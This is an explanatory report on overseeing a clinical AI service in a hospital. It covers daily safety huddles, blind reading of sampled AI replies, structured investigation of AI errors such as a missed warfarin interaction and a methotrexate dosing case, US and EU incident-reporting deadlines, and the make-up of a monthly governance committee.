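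The study with the strongest design is *Proactive huddles to reduce missed nursing care* (Vexler, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2025), which randomly assigned ten wards of one hospital to huddles or usual care. For three months, nurses on five wards met twice each weekday for about five minutes and said which tasks they might not finish. Their score for missed care, on a scale from 1 to 4, fell from 1.59 to 1.49, while the score on the other wards rose from 1.59 to 1.62. The effect is small and based on nurses' reports of their own work. The analysis also did not account for the tendency of nurses on the same ward to resemble one another, so the result is less certain than its *p* value suggests.

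Better coordination explained part of the fall in missed care on the huddle wards, but nurses' greater awareness of what was going on around them did not. In the huddles, a nurse who had time would take over a dressing that a colleague could not get to. An AI huddle should probably also give somebody a job to do before it ends.

### Software problems in a huddle

Menon and colleagues come closest to answering whether a huddle can find software faults. They reviewed notes from 249 huddles in College Station and found 3,270 safety concerns, of which 245, about one a day, involved the electronic health record. In 41.6% of these the technology was working incorrectly, and in another 25.7% it was not working at all. One patient received 20 mg of a drug instead of 10 mg because the record did not show that the scanned dose was part of a package.

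In two databases of safety incidents that Menon and colleagues cite, information technology accounted for 0.1% and 0.2% of reports. The comparison is loose because those databases collect different things, but it fits what the researchers had seen elsewhere. Dean Sittig, one of the researchers, says in Healio's *Expanding clinic huddles to other staff members reduces burnout, identifies IT issues* (2018) that they had "very little luck getting users to report all but the most egregious errors" and that staff seemed to feel safe raising errors in a huddle. The hospital was also unusual. It was new and rewarded staff for great catches, and Hardeep Singh, another of the researchers, says in AMA's *EHR safety concerns uncovered, addressed with daily huddle* that he doubts many places take huddles as seriously.

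None of these studies tested an AI service, and most measured what staff thought of their workplace. Even the College Station huddles could only collect problems that somebody had already noticed. Staff can easily notice a frozen screen or a misdirected printout, but a drug warning missing from a fluent message is hard to spot. If the service sends the message straight to the patient, staff may never read it. Unlike a ward huddle, an AI huddle therefore needs people to read a selection of the service's output before the meeting.

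### Who attends and what they discuss

Five people are enough for the invented service:

- The clinical owner, or a named deputy, decides whether the service is safe to continue as it is.
- The clinician on duty has been using its recommendations and knows which ones colleagues distrust.
- The on-call engineer speaks for the technical owner and reports overnight alarms and changes to connected systems.
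- The safety lead runs the meeting and keeps the record.
- Someone from patient support reports complaints and the questions that patients phone in with.

The staff who answer patients' calls are the easiest to forget when choosing who attends the huddle. Patients may be the only people who read the service's replies, so these staff can be the first to hear that a reply made no sense. When the HUSH team revised its nine features, it added attendance by a range of staff, including non-clinical staff, and ranked this among the three most important.

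Getting doctors to come is harder. They attended 15 of the 105 huddles in Brazil, while nurses attended all of them. If neither the clinical owner nor the deputy can come, the safety lead should phone one of them before the meeting ends, because the people present may not have the authority to restrict the service.

The agenda could look like this:

| Minutes | Item | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
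| 0–2 | Actions that have fallen due | The record of earlier huddles |
| 2–7 | Safety events, near misses, alarms and complaints since yesterday | On-call notes, staff reports, patients' calls |
| 7–9 | Yesterday's case reading | Number of cases read, faults found, the most serious one |
| 9–10 | Measures that have crossed a threshold or are close to one | A one-page summary from the monitoring software |
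| 10–12 | Risks today | Planned updates, maintenance of connected systems, gaps in staffing |
| 12–15 | Decisions | The safety lead reads out each action, its owner and its deadline |

The monitoring software should fill in its page before anyone arrives at the huddle. In *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows*, a medical director at the Mayo Clinic says data from the clinic's command center are the template for its morning huddles. Those huddles deal with where to send patients, not with software faults, but they suggest that people will look at charts if the meeting is built around them. Staff on the HUSH wards, by contrast, had to remember the chart as an extra task.

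Fifteen minutes is tight, though other hospitals manage with less time per item. Relias Media's *Hospitals leverage safety huddles to reduce patient harm, drive culture change* describes a huddle that covers 20 items, including problems with the electronic record, in 20 minutes, after the hospital cut the meeting's length by more than half. The safety lead has to stop discussion of causes, which belongs in a separate investigation.

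The huddle can pause the service, open a triggered review or postpone an update, but only the monthly committee can approve an update or change a cut-off or threshold. The huddle doesn't vote, and anyone with the authority to pause the service alone overnight keeps it during the 8:30 huddle.

A common objection is that daily meetings turn into ritual, and the Brazilian checklist shows how that can happen. Five of its 23 questions got the same answer on all 105 days, including "Can we do anything today to protect our patients?", to which staff always answered yes. Staff learn nothing from a question that always has the same answer, and they soon stop thinking about it. "Is monitoring working?" would have the same problem. It is better to ask about something that changes, such as how many messages the readers read yesterday and which was the worst.

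### One morning at the invented service

Suppose two actions are due on a Wednesday. The engineer has corrected an out-of-date pager number, but a new list of nurses for the fallback workflow is late. The safety lead sets a new date for the list and tells the nursing manager.

The patient support representative then reports a call from a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The service had suggested ibuprofen for her back pain, and she wanted to know whether that was safe. Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. She had not taken any, so this is a near miss. The on-call engineer reports no problems overnight.

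Readers checked 50 messages yesterday and found one serious fault, a reply that recommended ibuprofen to another patient on a blood thinner. Nothing on the service's page would have prompted anyone to act. It shows 41 overrides among 400 recommendations, below the control chart's upper limit of about 48. The cumulative sum has risen from 9 to 16, but its limit is 28.

When the safety lead asks about changes, the engineer mentions that the team in charge of the health record altered the template for long-term medicines on Monday at 4 p.m. No one had thought it concerned the AI. Each of the three reports looks minor alone, but together they suggest that the service may no longer see blood thinners. The group does not try to prove it. By 8:44 the record has these entries:

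| Action | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Require a clinician's approval for every reply to a patient on a blood thinner | Clinical owner | 9:00 today |
| Find the replies sent to such patients since Monday at 4 p.m., read them and phone anyone at risk | Clinician on duty, with a pharmacist | Noon today |
| Run the same test questions with the old and new templates | On-call engineer | 3 p.m. today |
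| Warn the hospital leaders' huddle that other software may use the template | Safety lead | 9:00 today |
| Postpone today's update to the automatic filter | Technical owner | Until the triggered review ends |

If 2% of messages come from patients on blood thinners, the first action requires nurses to approve about 40 replies a day, which takes two hours at three minutes each. Pausing all the replies would give them 100 hours of work a day. The engineer has to identify the patients on blood thinners from pharmacy records, because the list in the template may be wrong. The second action covers about 70 replies.

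The record also lists who attended, how many cases the readers read and what they found. If they found nothing, the entry says so, for example "No faults in 50 messages", because a blank line could mean that nobody looked. Case numbers replace patients' names, in line with Chang and colleagues, who kept identifiable health information out of their template. An action stays on the list until its owner has finished it or a higher-level huddle has accepted it.

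### Reading the cases

Reading the 50 messages a day takes about two and a half hours, at three minutes each. Two clinicians can share the work and consult a pharmacist about medicines. The clinicians should not have built the service or approved its launch, and they need protected time, or the reading will be the first task they drop on a busy day.

As in the sampling example, 40 of the messages come from the automatic filter and ten are chosen at random. Readers also see any message behind a complaint or a safety event. The safety lead should count those separately because they would distort the estimate of how often the service goes wrong. Readers should also review a few treatment recommendations, including some that clinicians accepted within seconds.

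Readers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when checking it would have shown it was wrong. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation sent at least a third of the erroneous drafts unedited. Automation bias may have affected them, although a full inbox could have had the same effect. A well-written reply is persuasive and may distract readers from what it leaves out.

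Changing the order of reading can counter this. The reader first sees only the patient's question and the relevant part of the record, and writes down what a safe answer must include: how urgent the problem is, which warnings apply and what the patient should do next. The reader then opens the AI's reply and compares it with the list. In the test by Fox and colleagues, language models found more omissions when they listed the facts first. People may or may not benefit as much, but they will have committed to an answer before seeing the AI's reply can influence them.

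A second reader then judges the same message without seeing the first reader's verdict. Neither reader should know whether the filter flagged the message, because a reader who knows it is one of the ten random ones will expect it to be fine. If nurses answer some of the messages, the safety lead can mix in their replies unmarked, so that readers don't know whether a colleague or the AI wrote the reply they are judging. This works only if the nurses and the AI don't write very differently.

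Independent second judgments are common in safety research. Shailaja Menon and Traber Giardina read all the College Station huddle notes separately before agreeing on which concerns involved the health record. At the children's hospital, a second team member independently categorized some of the concerns during the first three months, and the two then discussed their differences. Both teams sorted reports written by other people, so neither example shows how much blind reading reduces automation bias.

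A second reading also gives an estimate of what both readers miss. If the first finds *a* faults, the second finds *b*, and *m* faults are on both lists, the total number is roughly:

*N ≈ a × b / m*

Suppose both readers check the same 1,500 messages over a month. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds ten, including six that the first also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so they both missed about four. The first reader caught roughly 60% of the faults and the second 50%. The formula assumes that the readers miss faults independently, which is as doubtful here as it is for a filter and a reader, so the true total is probably above 20.

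Reading all 50 messages twice takes five hours a day, which a provider might manage for the first month. After that, a second reader could spend half an hour a day reading ten of the 50. Ten messages a day are too few to repeat the estimate each month, but enough to show when the two readers have started to disagree about what counts as a fault.

Fatigue is a serious objection to daily reading, and it can be mistaken for an improvement in the service because a tired reader finds fewer faults. Suppose the first reader finds 12 faults in the first month and five in the fourth. The service may have improved, or the reader may have stopped paying attention. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. If the reader caught 60% of the planted errors in the first month and 25% in the fourth, the estimate for both months is about 20 real faults, and the service is no safer than before. The remedy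 is then to change the readers, shorten the sessions or rotate the work more often.

### A pilot in which clinicians read everything

Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* describes the virtual-care company's pilot of an assistant that answers patients' health questions. The company offered the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model, to half of its patients from June to August 2025. Before launch, staff listed the ways it might fail and tried to provoke unsafe answers. A separate classifier, trained on 200 earlier conversations, sorted each query as standard, high-risk or an emergency.

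For seven weeks, physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read every clinical interaction daily. They judged 96% of the reviewed responses accurate, and the company reports that none contained a diagnosis or left a safety risk unaddressed. The classifier sorted 80% of queries correctly. The guardrail did not trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, although the company says the assistant's guidance was still accurate and directed patients to suitable care. The company concludes that testing before launch is not enough to find gaps like these.

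Included Health built the assistant, organized the review and benefits from a good result. The full article's publication in *NEJM Catalyst*, a peer-reviewed journal, in July 2026 offers some reassurance, but nobody outside the company appears to have judged the responses again. The company's summary doesn't give the number of responses or indicate whether readers formed their own view before seeing the assistant's answer. If seeing the answer made them more likely to agree with it, the 96% figure is too high.

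The pilot shows that a company can organize complete daily reading for several weeks, but continuing it for longer would be much harder. The invented service would need 100 hours of reading a day, and if 4% of its messages were inaccurate, readers would have 80 of them to discuss every morning. Complete reading therefore suits a launch or the days after a major update.

### When a daily meeting is too much

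Even a large service will often have no new faults to discuss. If the first reader finds 12 faults a month, and they fall at random, about two mornings in three will have none. On those days the huddle should take three minutes and cover open actions, today's changes, and the number of messages read. The short meeting is still worthwhile, because the Wednesday fault was discovered only when the engineer mentioned a change that nobody had connected with the AI.

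Many services don't need a huddle of their own. Staff can review a sepsis model used on a few wards in two minutes of the huddle those wards already hold. A nurse reports how many alerts staff received, which seemed wrong and whether any patient deteriorated without one. The hospital must still name a clinical owner and send someone who can act on the reports, or everyone will start skipping the item. A hospital with a dozen such tools could cover them together in its hospital-wide huddle, as College Station did with its health record.

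A weekly huddle may be realistic for a small clinic. Panayiotou, Higgs and Foy (2020), in *Exploring the feasibility of patient safety huddles in general practice*, surveyed practices in West Yorkshire and interviewed seven staff. None of the interviewees' practices held meetings more than once a week, time was the main obstacle, and only about a quarter of survey respondents were keen to start huddles. Only 34 of 306 practices responded, so the results can't be generalized to all of them, but the others probably didn't have more time. *Nurse practitioner led implementation of huddles for staff in long term care* describes a program that began with three or four huddles a week and cut them to two after three weeks because staff asked for fewer.

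A longer interval between reviews is safer when the AI handles few messages. If a fault spoils one message in 100 and each review catches it, a clinic whose AI answers 20 messages a day can expect 0.7 exposures before a weekly meeting, while the invented service can expect ten before a daily one. The clinic still needs a named person to deal with alarms and worrying reports on the day they arrive, because a patient who has received dangerous advice can't wait for the next weekly meeting.

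## Investigating a single failure

The Wednesday huddle restricted replies to patients on blood thinners without proving what had gone wrong. Finding the causes takes longer than a huddle and involves more detail than a monthly committee has time for. The safety lead therefore gathers a small group to reconstruct the event from its records, work out the causes and decide what should change.

Few services could investigate every fault this way. If readers find 12 faults a month and each investigation takes 20 staff hours, the work takes 240 hours a month, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The invented service might fully investigate any event that harmed a patient, any near miss that could have caused serious harm, and any fault that returns after staff thought they had fixed it.

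### Why AI events go unreported

Hospitals often learn about safety events from patients and their families. The near miss with warfarin was discovered because the patient phoned to query the service's reply. But as Joyce and colleagues point out, most clinical AI is invisible to patients. If a risk model wrongly ranks a patient as low-risk, she will complain about the long wait rather than the model, because she has never heard of the model.

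Staff can miss the connection too. A nurse may report a wrong dose in a discharge letter without knowing that software drafted the letter. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors center at the MedStar Health hospital group, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that users may blame something completely different. Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI evaluation and governance at Duke Health in North Carolina, adds that an AI system can repeat the same error across many patients before anyone notices. If ten nurses on ten wards each report one wrong dose without mentioning the tool, the reports will look like ten unrelated slips.

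### Duke's AI flag

Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, chose to add an AI flag to the form staff already use to report safety events, so they don't have to learn a separate system. When somebody ticks the flag, a clinician who knows about AI and a monitor from the AI governance team join the hospital's usual review. They look for the root cause with the tool's clinical owner and its model owner, whose role is similar to the technical owner's.

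The clinical reviewer records the failure's severity and cause, the response, and the harm it could have caused, even if it caused none. The two owners then fix the problem. Severe events also go to the leaders of AI governance. Staff can send other concerns, such as a confusing screen or suspected unfairness, to a central inbox.

In March 2026 Economou said Duke was still introducing the flag, and there are no published figures on how many events it catches. Ratwani calls a similar option in MedStar's reporting system "a weak solution", because it works only if the person reporting suspects the AI. MedStar is therefore working toward testing its AI tools regularly, which doesn't depend on anyone filing a report.

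His criticism is fair, but a hospital could make the flag less dependent on staff suspecting that AI was involved. The form could automatically list every AI tool that had recently processed the patient's record. The AI reviewer could also read a random sample of unflagged reports. If five in 100 involved AI, and staff filed 1,000 unflagged reports a month, about 50 events involving AI would be going unflagged each month.

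### Reconstructing the event

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss patients who died or had complications. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar conferences for clinical AI. They would review harm and near misses, including those where the AI's role is uncertain but plausible. They would also review clinicians' use of unapproved consumer chatbots for patient care.

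Under the proposal, the clinician who reports the event fills in a short form. Its 12 fields cover the setting, the tool, the user's role, and the tool's input and output. The clinician also writes down what a safe output would have contained, which makes the failure specific. An investigator can learn much more from "the reply should have warned against ibuprofen" than from "the reply was bad".

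An investigator adds the technical history:

- the version of the model, with its instructions, settings and guardrails
- where the input data came from, and whether any were missing or out of date
- the use the hospital had approved, and how staff used the tool in practice
- whether monitoring should have caught the event, and why it didn't

Staff need to save the input, the output, the version, the logs and a record of what the user saw on screen. The screen record matters because the model may have produced a warning that was hidden in a collapsed panel. A language model can answer the same question differently the next time, so the saved output may be the only proof that anything went wrong. If an investigator repeats the question 20 times and gets 20 good answers, the fault could still occur in about one run in seven.

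Mui and colleagues say a review should continue even when evidence is missing. The group should classify what it can and record the gap as a weakness to fix. For example, if nobody can tell which version answered the patient, the hospital needs better logs, whatever else the group concludes.

The group then classifies the event in four parts. The *trigger* is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the *mechanism* is how the AI or the workflow around it produced the risk. The *clinical pathway* is the effect on care, and the *corrective action* is what the hospital will do about it.

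Suppose the engineer's test on Wednesday shows that the new record template moved blood thinners to a field that the service doesn't read. The trigger was the template change, and the mechanism was that the model answered without the blood thinners in its input. The clinical pathway was unsafe advice about painkillers. The corrective action might be to make the service read the new field and hold replies whenever its medication list differs from the pharmacy's.

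A single chain like this can hide an organizational cause. The template team didn't warn the AI's owners because no procedure required it, and the next template change could cause a different fault in the same way. Mui and colleagues ask reviewers to look for where risk entered at every stage, from the patient's record to the hospital's oversight, so that they don't have to choose between blaming the model and blaming the clinician. The group should list every contributing cause, even if the case summary includes only one mechanism.

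### The methotrexate case

Mui and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hypothetical case. A 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis visits a new primary care physician. The records from her old clinic list folic acid and 10 mg of oral methotrexate, but not how often she should take the methotrexate. Her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, and she asks for a refill. Her vital signs and blood tests are normal.

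Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week. A patient who took ten milligrams every day instead of once a week would get seven times the intended dose, which could damage her liver, suppress her production of blood cells or kill her.

The physician's AI tool is Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic. It recommends refilling the drug at 10 mg daily, continuing routine monitoring and repeating the blood tests in six weeks. A safe answer would have identified daily dosing as a dangerous error, advised the physician to check the dose before refilling, and warned of toxicity. The review classifies the case as follows:

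| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An incomplete medication history, and a pill bottle that said "daily" |
| Mechanism | The model deferred to a wrong outside source and didn't recognize the danger of taking methotrexate daily |
| Clinical pathway | An inappropriate recommendation that could cause severe harm if the physician accepted it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on methotrexate frequency; a step to verify the medication history; a warning when outside records for a high-risk drug are incomplete; pharmacist review of high-risk refills; monitoring of similar refills |

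The classification leaves out that the model failed to follow a standing instruction to name any missing information that its recommendation depended on. The old clinic's records gave no frequency, and the model did not mention this. Adding another instruction of the same kind would therefore be a poor fix.

In a real review, the reviewers would also need to find out how the patient had been taking her tablets and tell the pharmacy about the label, since other patients may have bottles with the same mistake. Mui and colleagues require an owner and a timeline for every corrective action, but they assign neither in their example.

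### How far the test goes

The other four constructed cases also concern medication. They involve an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin, an antibiotic for a child with no dose calculated, an estrogen contraceptive for a woman with a previous blood clot, and surgery on a patient who takes long-term steroids. Two clinicians classified each of the five cases on the four parts and agreed on all 20 classifications.

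The result is weak evidence that other reviewers would agree. The raters' initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, and every case has one clear error. The published classifications are free-text descriptions, and the paper doesn't explain how similar two descriptions had to be to count as agreement. Even if the 20 classifications were independent, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 15% by the rule of three. They come from only five cases, so the uncertainty is larger.

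This test did not include live events, so whether the method prevents repeat failures is unknown. Mui and colleagues acknowledge this and add that early programs will mostly review events in which clinicians noticed the AI's involvement. Events in which clinicians didn't notice it may go unreported, and better investigation can't make up for that.

### Surgical conferences and software reviews

Software teams have a similar practice, the *blameless post-incident review*. After an outage, engineers write down what happened minute by minute, how many users it affected, what contributed to it and who will fix each weakness. Google's error-budget policy requires such a review after a large outage.

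At a surgical conference, colleagues discuss the case and judge whether the harm was preventable and what a careful clinician would have done. Engineers can often rerun the failed system, which a surgeon can't do with an operation. Clinical AI can sometimes be rerun, but the vendor may have replaced the model before the hospital starts investigating. For the Wednesday event, a pharmacist has to judge how dangerous the ibuprofen advice was, and an engineer has to explain why the template change passed its tests.

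In both traditions, reviewers ask why an action made sense at the time rather than look for a culprit. This is partly practical, because an engineer who expects punishment has a reason to leave things out of the timeline. Blameless reviews still hold people responsible for the fixes. They also don't excuse deliberate misuse, for which Joyce and colleagues recommend retraining or, in serious cases, withdrawing the user's access.

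Google has published some of its reviews, while hospitals tend to keep theirs private. In the United States, a hospital that reviews AI events within a qualifying patient-safety system may get legal protection for the material, which encourages people to speak freely. But another hospital with the same tool may never hear of the fault as a result. Mui and colleagues suggest sharing cases without patients' identities, and Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider liability protections for hospitals that share what they learn.

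The review leader should be independent of the AI's developers and vendor, and needs the authority to assign fixes to other departments. Mui and colleagues recommend adapting an existing quality or peer-review group, which saves the hospital from building a parallel system.

### Choosing a fix that will last

Safety engineers generally prefer a fix that works without anyone having to remember it. Mui and colleagues don't rank their corrective actions, but this principle suggests an order for the methotrexate case, with a simple reminder added at the bottom:

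| Action, strongest first | How it can still fail |
|---|---|
| Software blocks any recommendation of daily methotrexate unless a specialist has confirmed the reason | The rule may not recognize "as printed on the bottle" |
| A pharmacist approves every refill of a high-risk drug | A busy pharmacist may trust the same wrong label |
| The physician must confirm the frequency with the old clinic | The physician may tick the box without calling |
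| A warning appears when outside records are incomplete | Staff who see many warnings stop reading them |
| An email reminds staff that methotrexate is usually weekly | People forget it, and new staff never receive it |

Monitoring similar refills is worthwhile, but it can only find the next error and so shouldn't be the only action.

These actions can differ greatly in how many errors they stop. Suppose the tool would mistakenly recommend daily methotrexate 20 times a year. A software check that catches 95% of these errors would let one through. If the only safeguard were a clinician who misses 75% of them, in line with the simulation results that Ratwani cites for AI-drafted replies, 15 would get through.

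A strong fix can also do harm. Some cancer treatments use methotrexate daily, and blocking all daily orders without exception would delay them. Building and testing a software check may take weeks, so a hospital should require a pharmacist's approval in the meantime, although this is a weaker safeguard.

### Checking that the fix worked

A fault may remain after an engineer changes the software and marks the task as done, so the safety lead, rather than the person who made the change, should close the action.

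For the methotrexate check, the safety lead could have staff rerun the original case many times, along with variants such as "every morning" and "seven tablets a week". Staff should also run correct weekly prescriptions to make sure the new rule doesn't block them.

The service then has to pass a test in live use. From the Wednesday huddle onward, nurses must approve each of the roughly 40 daily replies to patients on blood thinners. Once the engineer has repaired the data feed, the nurses can keep approving replies until they have seen 300 without the fault, which takes about eight days. By the rule of three, the fault rate is then probably below 1%, or below 1.7% if the nurses notice only 60% of faults. If the provider accepts that level of risk, it can lift the restriction.

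The questions that exposed the fault should be added to the 200 that the service answers every night. The fault would then show up the next morning if a later update brought it back. Each action stays in the hazard log, with its owner and deadline, until the safety lead closes it.

### Reporting to regulators

The law may require a report long before an investigation is complete. In the United States, the duty to report depends on whether the tool counts as a medical device. Some decision-support software does, but many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority.

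Hospitals have ten work days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The count starts when the hospital becomes aware of the event, which under eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803* is when its medical personnel obtain the information. If a nurse learns on a Wednesday that a patient bled after following a device's advice, the report is due by the Wednesday two weeks later, barring public holidays. The hospital must include what it reasonably knows, but according to FindLaw's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, it need not investigate beyond that.

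The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), gives manufacturers two days to report a serious public health threat and ten to report a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health. They have 15 days to report other serious incidents, according to Medical Device HQ's *Article 87*. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to extend the 15-day limit to 30 days for certain incidents, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), but this is not yet law. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an event is reportable should still report it by the deadline, according to the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *How to report a serious incident*.

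| Law | Who reports to whom | Event | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Hospital to FDA and manufacturer | Death | 10 work days |
| US device rules | Hospital to manufacturer, or to FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Serious injury | 10 work days |
| US device rules | Manufacturer to FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 calendar days |
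| US device rules | Manufacturer to FDA | Event that FDA has designated, or that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | 5 work days |
| EU device rules | Manufacturer to national authority | Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| EU device rules | Manufacturer to national authority | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| EU device rules | Manufacturer to national authority | Other serious incident | 15 days |
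| EU AI Act, for high-risk medical devices from August 2028 | Vendor to national authority | Infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

A US hospital doesn't have to report a near miss, in which a malfunction hurt nobody, but the manufacturer must report it if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Potential outcomes also count in the EU, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2023). If the invented service were a medical device, its manufacturer might therefore have to report the ibuprofen advice in both the US and the EU. It can do so only if it knows about the event, so hospitals have good reason to tell vendors about near misses.

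The AI Act separately requires vendors of high-risk systems to report incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* generally requires a report within 15 days, or ten if somebody has died. For AI medical devices, the article covers only infringements of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination against a group of patients. If a device injures a patient, the manufacturer reports the injury only once, under the device rules.

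Under EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these high-risk rules won't apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028. The regulation exempts systems put on the market before then unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A vendor that replaces the model in an old product after August 2028 may therefore bring that product under the Act.

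### When vendor and hospital share the service

The AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer". A hospital that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, so it has the vendor's duties too.

A hospital that has purchased a high-risk system will have to tell the vendor immediately about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the hospital to suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months is too short for an annual audit, which may uncover an event from 11 months earlier, so a hospital should keep logs longer where privacy law allows.

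In draft guidance from 2025, the European Commission interpreted "immediately" as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the hospital, according to Freshfields. Under the draft, an indirect link between the AI and the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report, as when the AI produces an incorrect medical analysis (Latham & Watkins). A vendor therefore can't assume that a clinician's approval removes that duty.

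Under Article 73, a vendor must tell the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A hospital can still cut off the system's output to protect patients, but it should ask the vendor to save the faulty version before repairing it.

The hospital knows what happened to the patient and the vendor holds the model's logs, so neither can usually explain a failure alone. Their contract should name a contact on each side, set a deadline for handing over logs and state who files each report. It should also cover the supplier of the underlying language model, which may hold the only record of a version change. Hospitals may have to bargain for these terms. Ratwani says vendors of electronic records typically have hold-harmless clauses that leave the hospital liable. He sees something similar happening with AI, because states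 are passing rules that put the burden on the organizations that deliver care.

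## The monthly committee

Huddles and investigations deal with one problem at a time. A provider also needs people who look at the service as a whole, decide whether it should continue in its present form and approve changes to it. Software can draw charts for them, but the charts protect people only if someone acts on them. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a workshop in April 2026, Lee described what hospitals call monitoring as "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

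### What a month shows that a day cannot

From a month's 12,000 recommendations, the committee can estimate the invented service's override rate to within about half a percentage point, compared with 2.7 points from a day's 400. It can therefore see slow changes that the huddle can't. At the workshop where Lee spoke, Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave an example from AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded conversations. The average progress note had grown from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. No physician would notice a 5% increase in the day's notes, but Yazdany is concerned that the longer notes may contain less of the doctor's reasoning.

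Pooling reports can also reveal a common cause. In one of Yazdany's cases, a doctor and a patient had agreed to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." On its own, this looks like a one-off mistake. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied safety problems reported by scribe users at a large US health system and found that the most significant risks came from transcription errors about medication and treatment. They could not determine how common such errors are, because users report only what they notice.

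At the hypothetical service, the huddle might close three seemingly unrelated problems in a month: the record template that hid blood thinners, a new laboratory code and a renamed clinic. The committee would see that each began when another team changed the health record without telling the AI's owners. It could then order one corrective action to cover all three.

The committee should also check whether earlier fixes worked. If the override rate was 10% in the week before a repair and 8% in the three weeks after it, the repair may not be the cause, because staff tend to act when a figure is unusually high, and such figures tend to fall anyway. The committee also needs more direct evidence, such as whether readers have seen the same fault again.

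### Members, quorum and conflicts of interest

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* collects recommendations that appear in at least two published frameworks. According to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a committee should include data scientists, AI developers, clinical experts, experts in ethics and law, and patients. The invented service's committee has nine voting members:

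| Member | What they are there to ask |
|---|---|
| Senior physician (chair) | Is the benefit to patients still worth the risk? |
| Nurse | Can nurses keep up with the approvals and the fallback workflow? |
| Pharmacist | Which of these drug errors could do the most harm? |
| Informatics specialist | What has changed in the health record? |
| Data scientist or statistician | Is this difference larger than chance would produce? |
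| Safety lead | Which actions are overdue, and which hazards are new? |
| Lawyer or compliance officer | Must anyone report this event, and what does the contract allow? |
| Operations manager | Who will do the extra work? |
| Patient representative | Would patients understand and accept this? |

Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025) reports that chief information officers sat on 63% of AI committees, while people with ethics roles sat on only 25%.

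One patient among eight professionals may find it hard to object. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes a separate board of patients and community members at the Mayo Clinic, which advises the clinic's leaders on AI and has written its own criteria for judging projects. A hospital could send difficult questions to a board like this, but the committee should still keep its patient member, who has a vote, because the board can only advise.

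A reasonable quorum would be six of the nine members, including the chair or a deputy, the data scientist, the safety lead and either the nurse or the pharmacist. Without a quorum, existing restrictions stay in force and nothing new goes live. The chair also needs the power to call a special meeting. Otherwise, if on-call staff pause the service two days after a regular meeting and only the committee can restart it, patients could lose the service for four weeks.

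Joyce and colleagues advise that a separate governance team oversee each deployment and that, "if possible", none of its members belong to the team that deployed the tool. People who chose a tool and persuaded colleagues to use it have a reason to interpret ambiguous results favorably. The clinical owner and the technical owner should therefore attend, present the data and answer questions, but not vote on their own service. The same rule should apply to AI developers, even though they are on the recommended list, and to anyone who takes fees from the vendor or is publishing research on the tool.

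Whoever the committee reports to can also have a conflict of interest. *AI healthcare governance framework*, a supplement to *From principles to practice* (2026), has the committee report to an executive-level or board-level body. The board is the safer choice if the executive bought the service.

### Papers and decisions

Members need the papers about a week before the meeting, or they will spend it reading. The invented committee receives six:

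| Paper | Author | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | Data scientist | Twelve months of performance, override rate, volume and faults found, with control limits |
| Results by group | Data scientist | The same measures by patient group, site and software version, with the number of cases and the margin of error |
| Safety events | Safety lead | Events and near misses grouped by cause, and completed investigations |
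| Actions | Safety lead | Overdue actions, checks on earlier fixes and changes to the hazard log |
| Change log | Technical owner | Changes made since the last meeting and changes that need approval |
| Patients' concerns | Patient support | Complaints and common questions |

Joyce and colleagues describe dashboards that Duke Health has built for its AI governance, patient-safety and quality committees. The dashboards show the number of issues, safety events and high-severity safety events, broken down by severity (harm, mitigated harm or near miss), AI tool and location. Duke normalizes the counts, which lets leaders compare tools that staff use more or less often. For example, a tool with ten reports in 20,000 uses has a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 uses, while a tool with four reports in 2,000 uses has a higher rate of 2 per 1,000.

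The counts omit events that nobody links to the AI, and they may rise only because more staff are using Duke's new flag. The committee should therefore compare the counts with what readers find in their daily samples.

It then chooses one of five decisions:

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Measures are within limits and no serious action is overdue | Overrides stay near 8% and readers find no new kind of fault |
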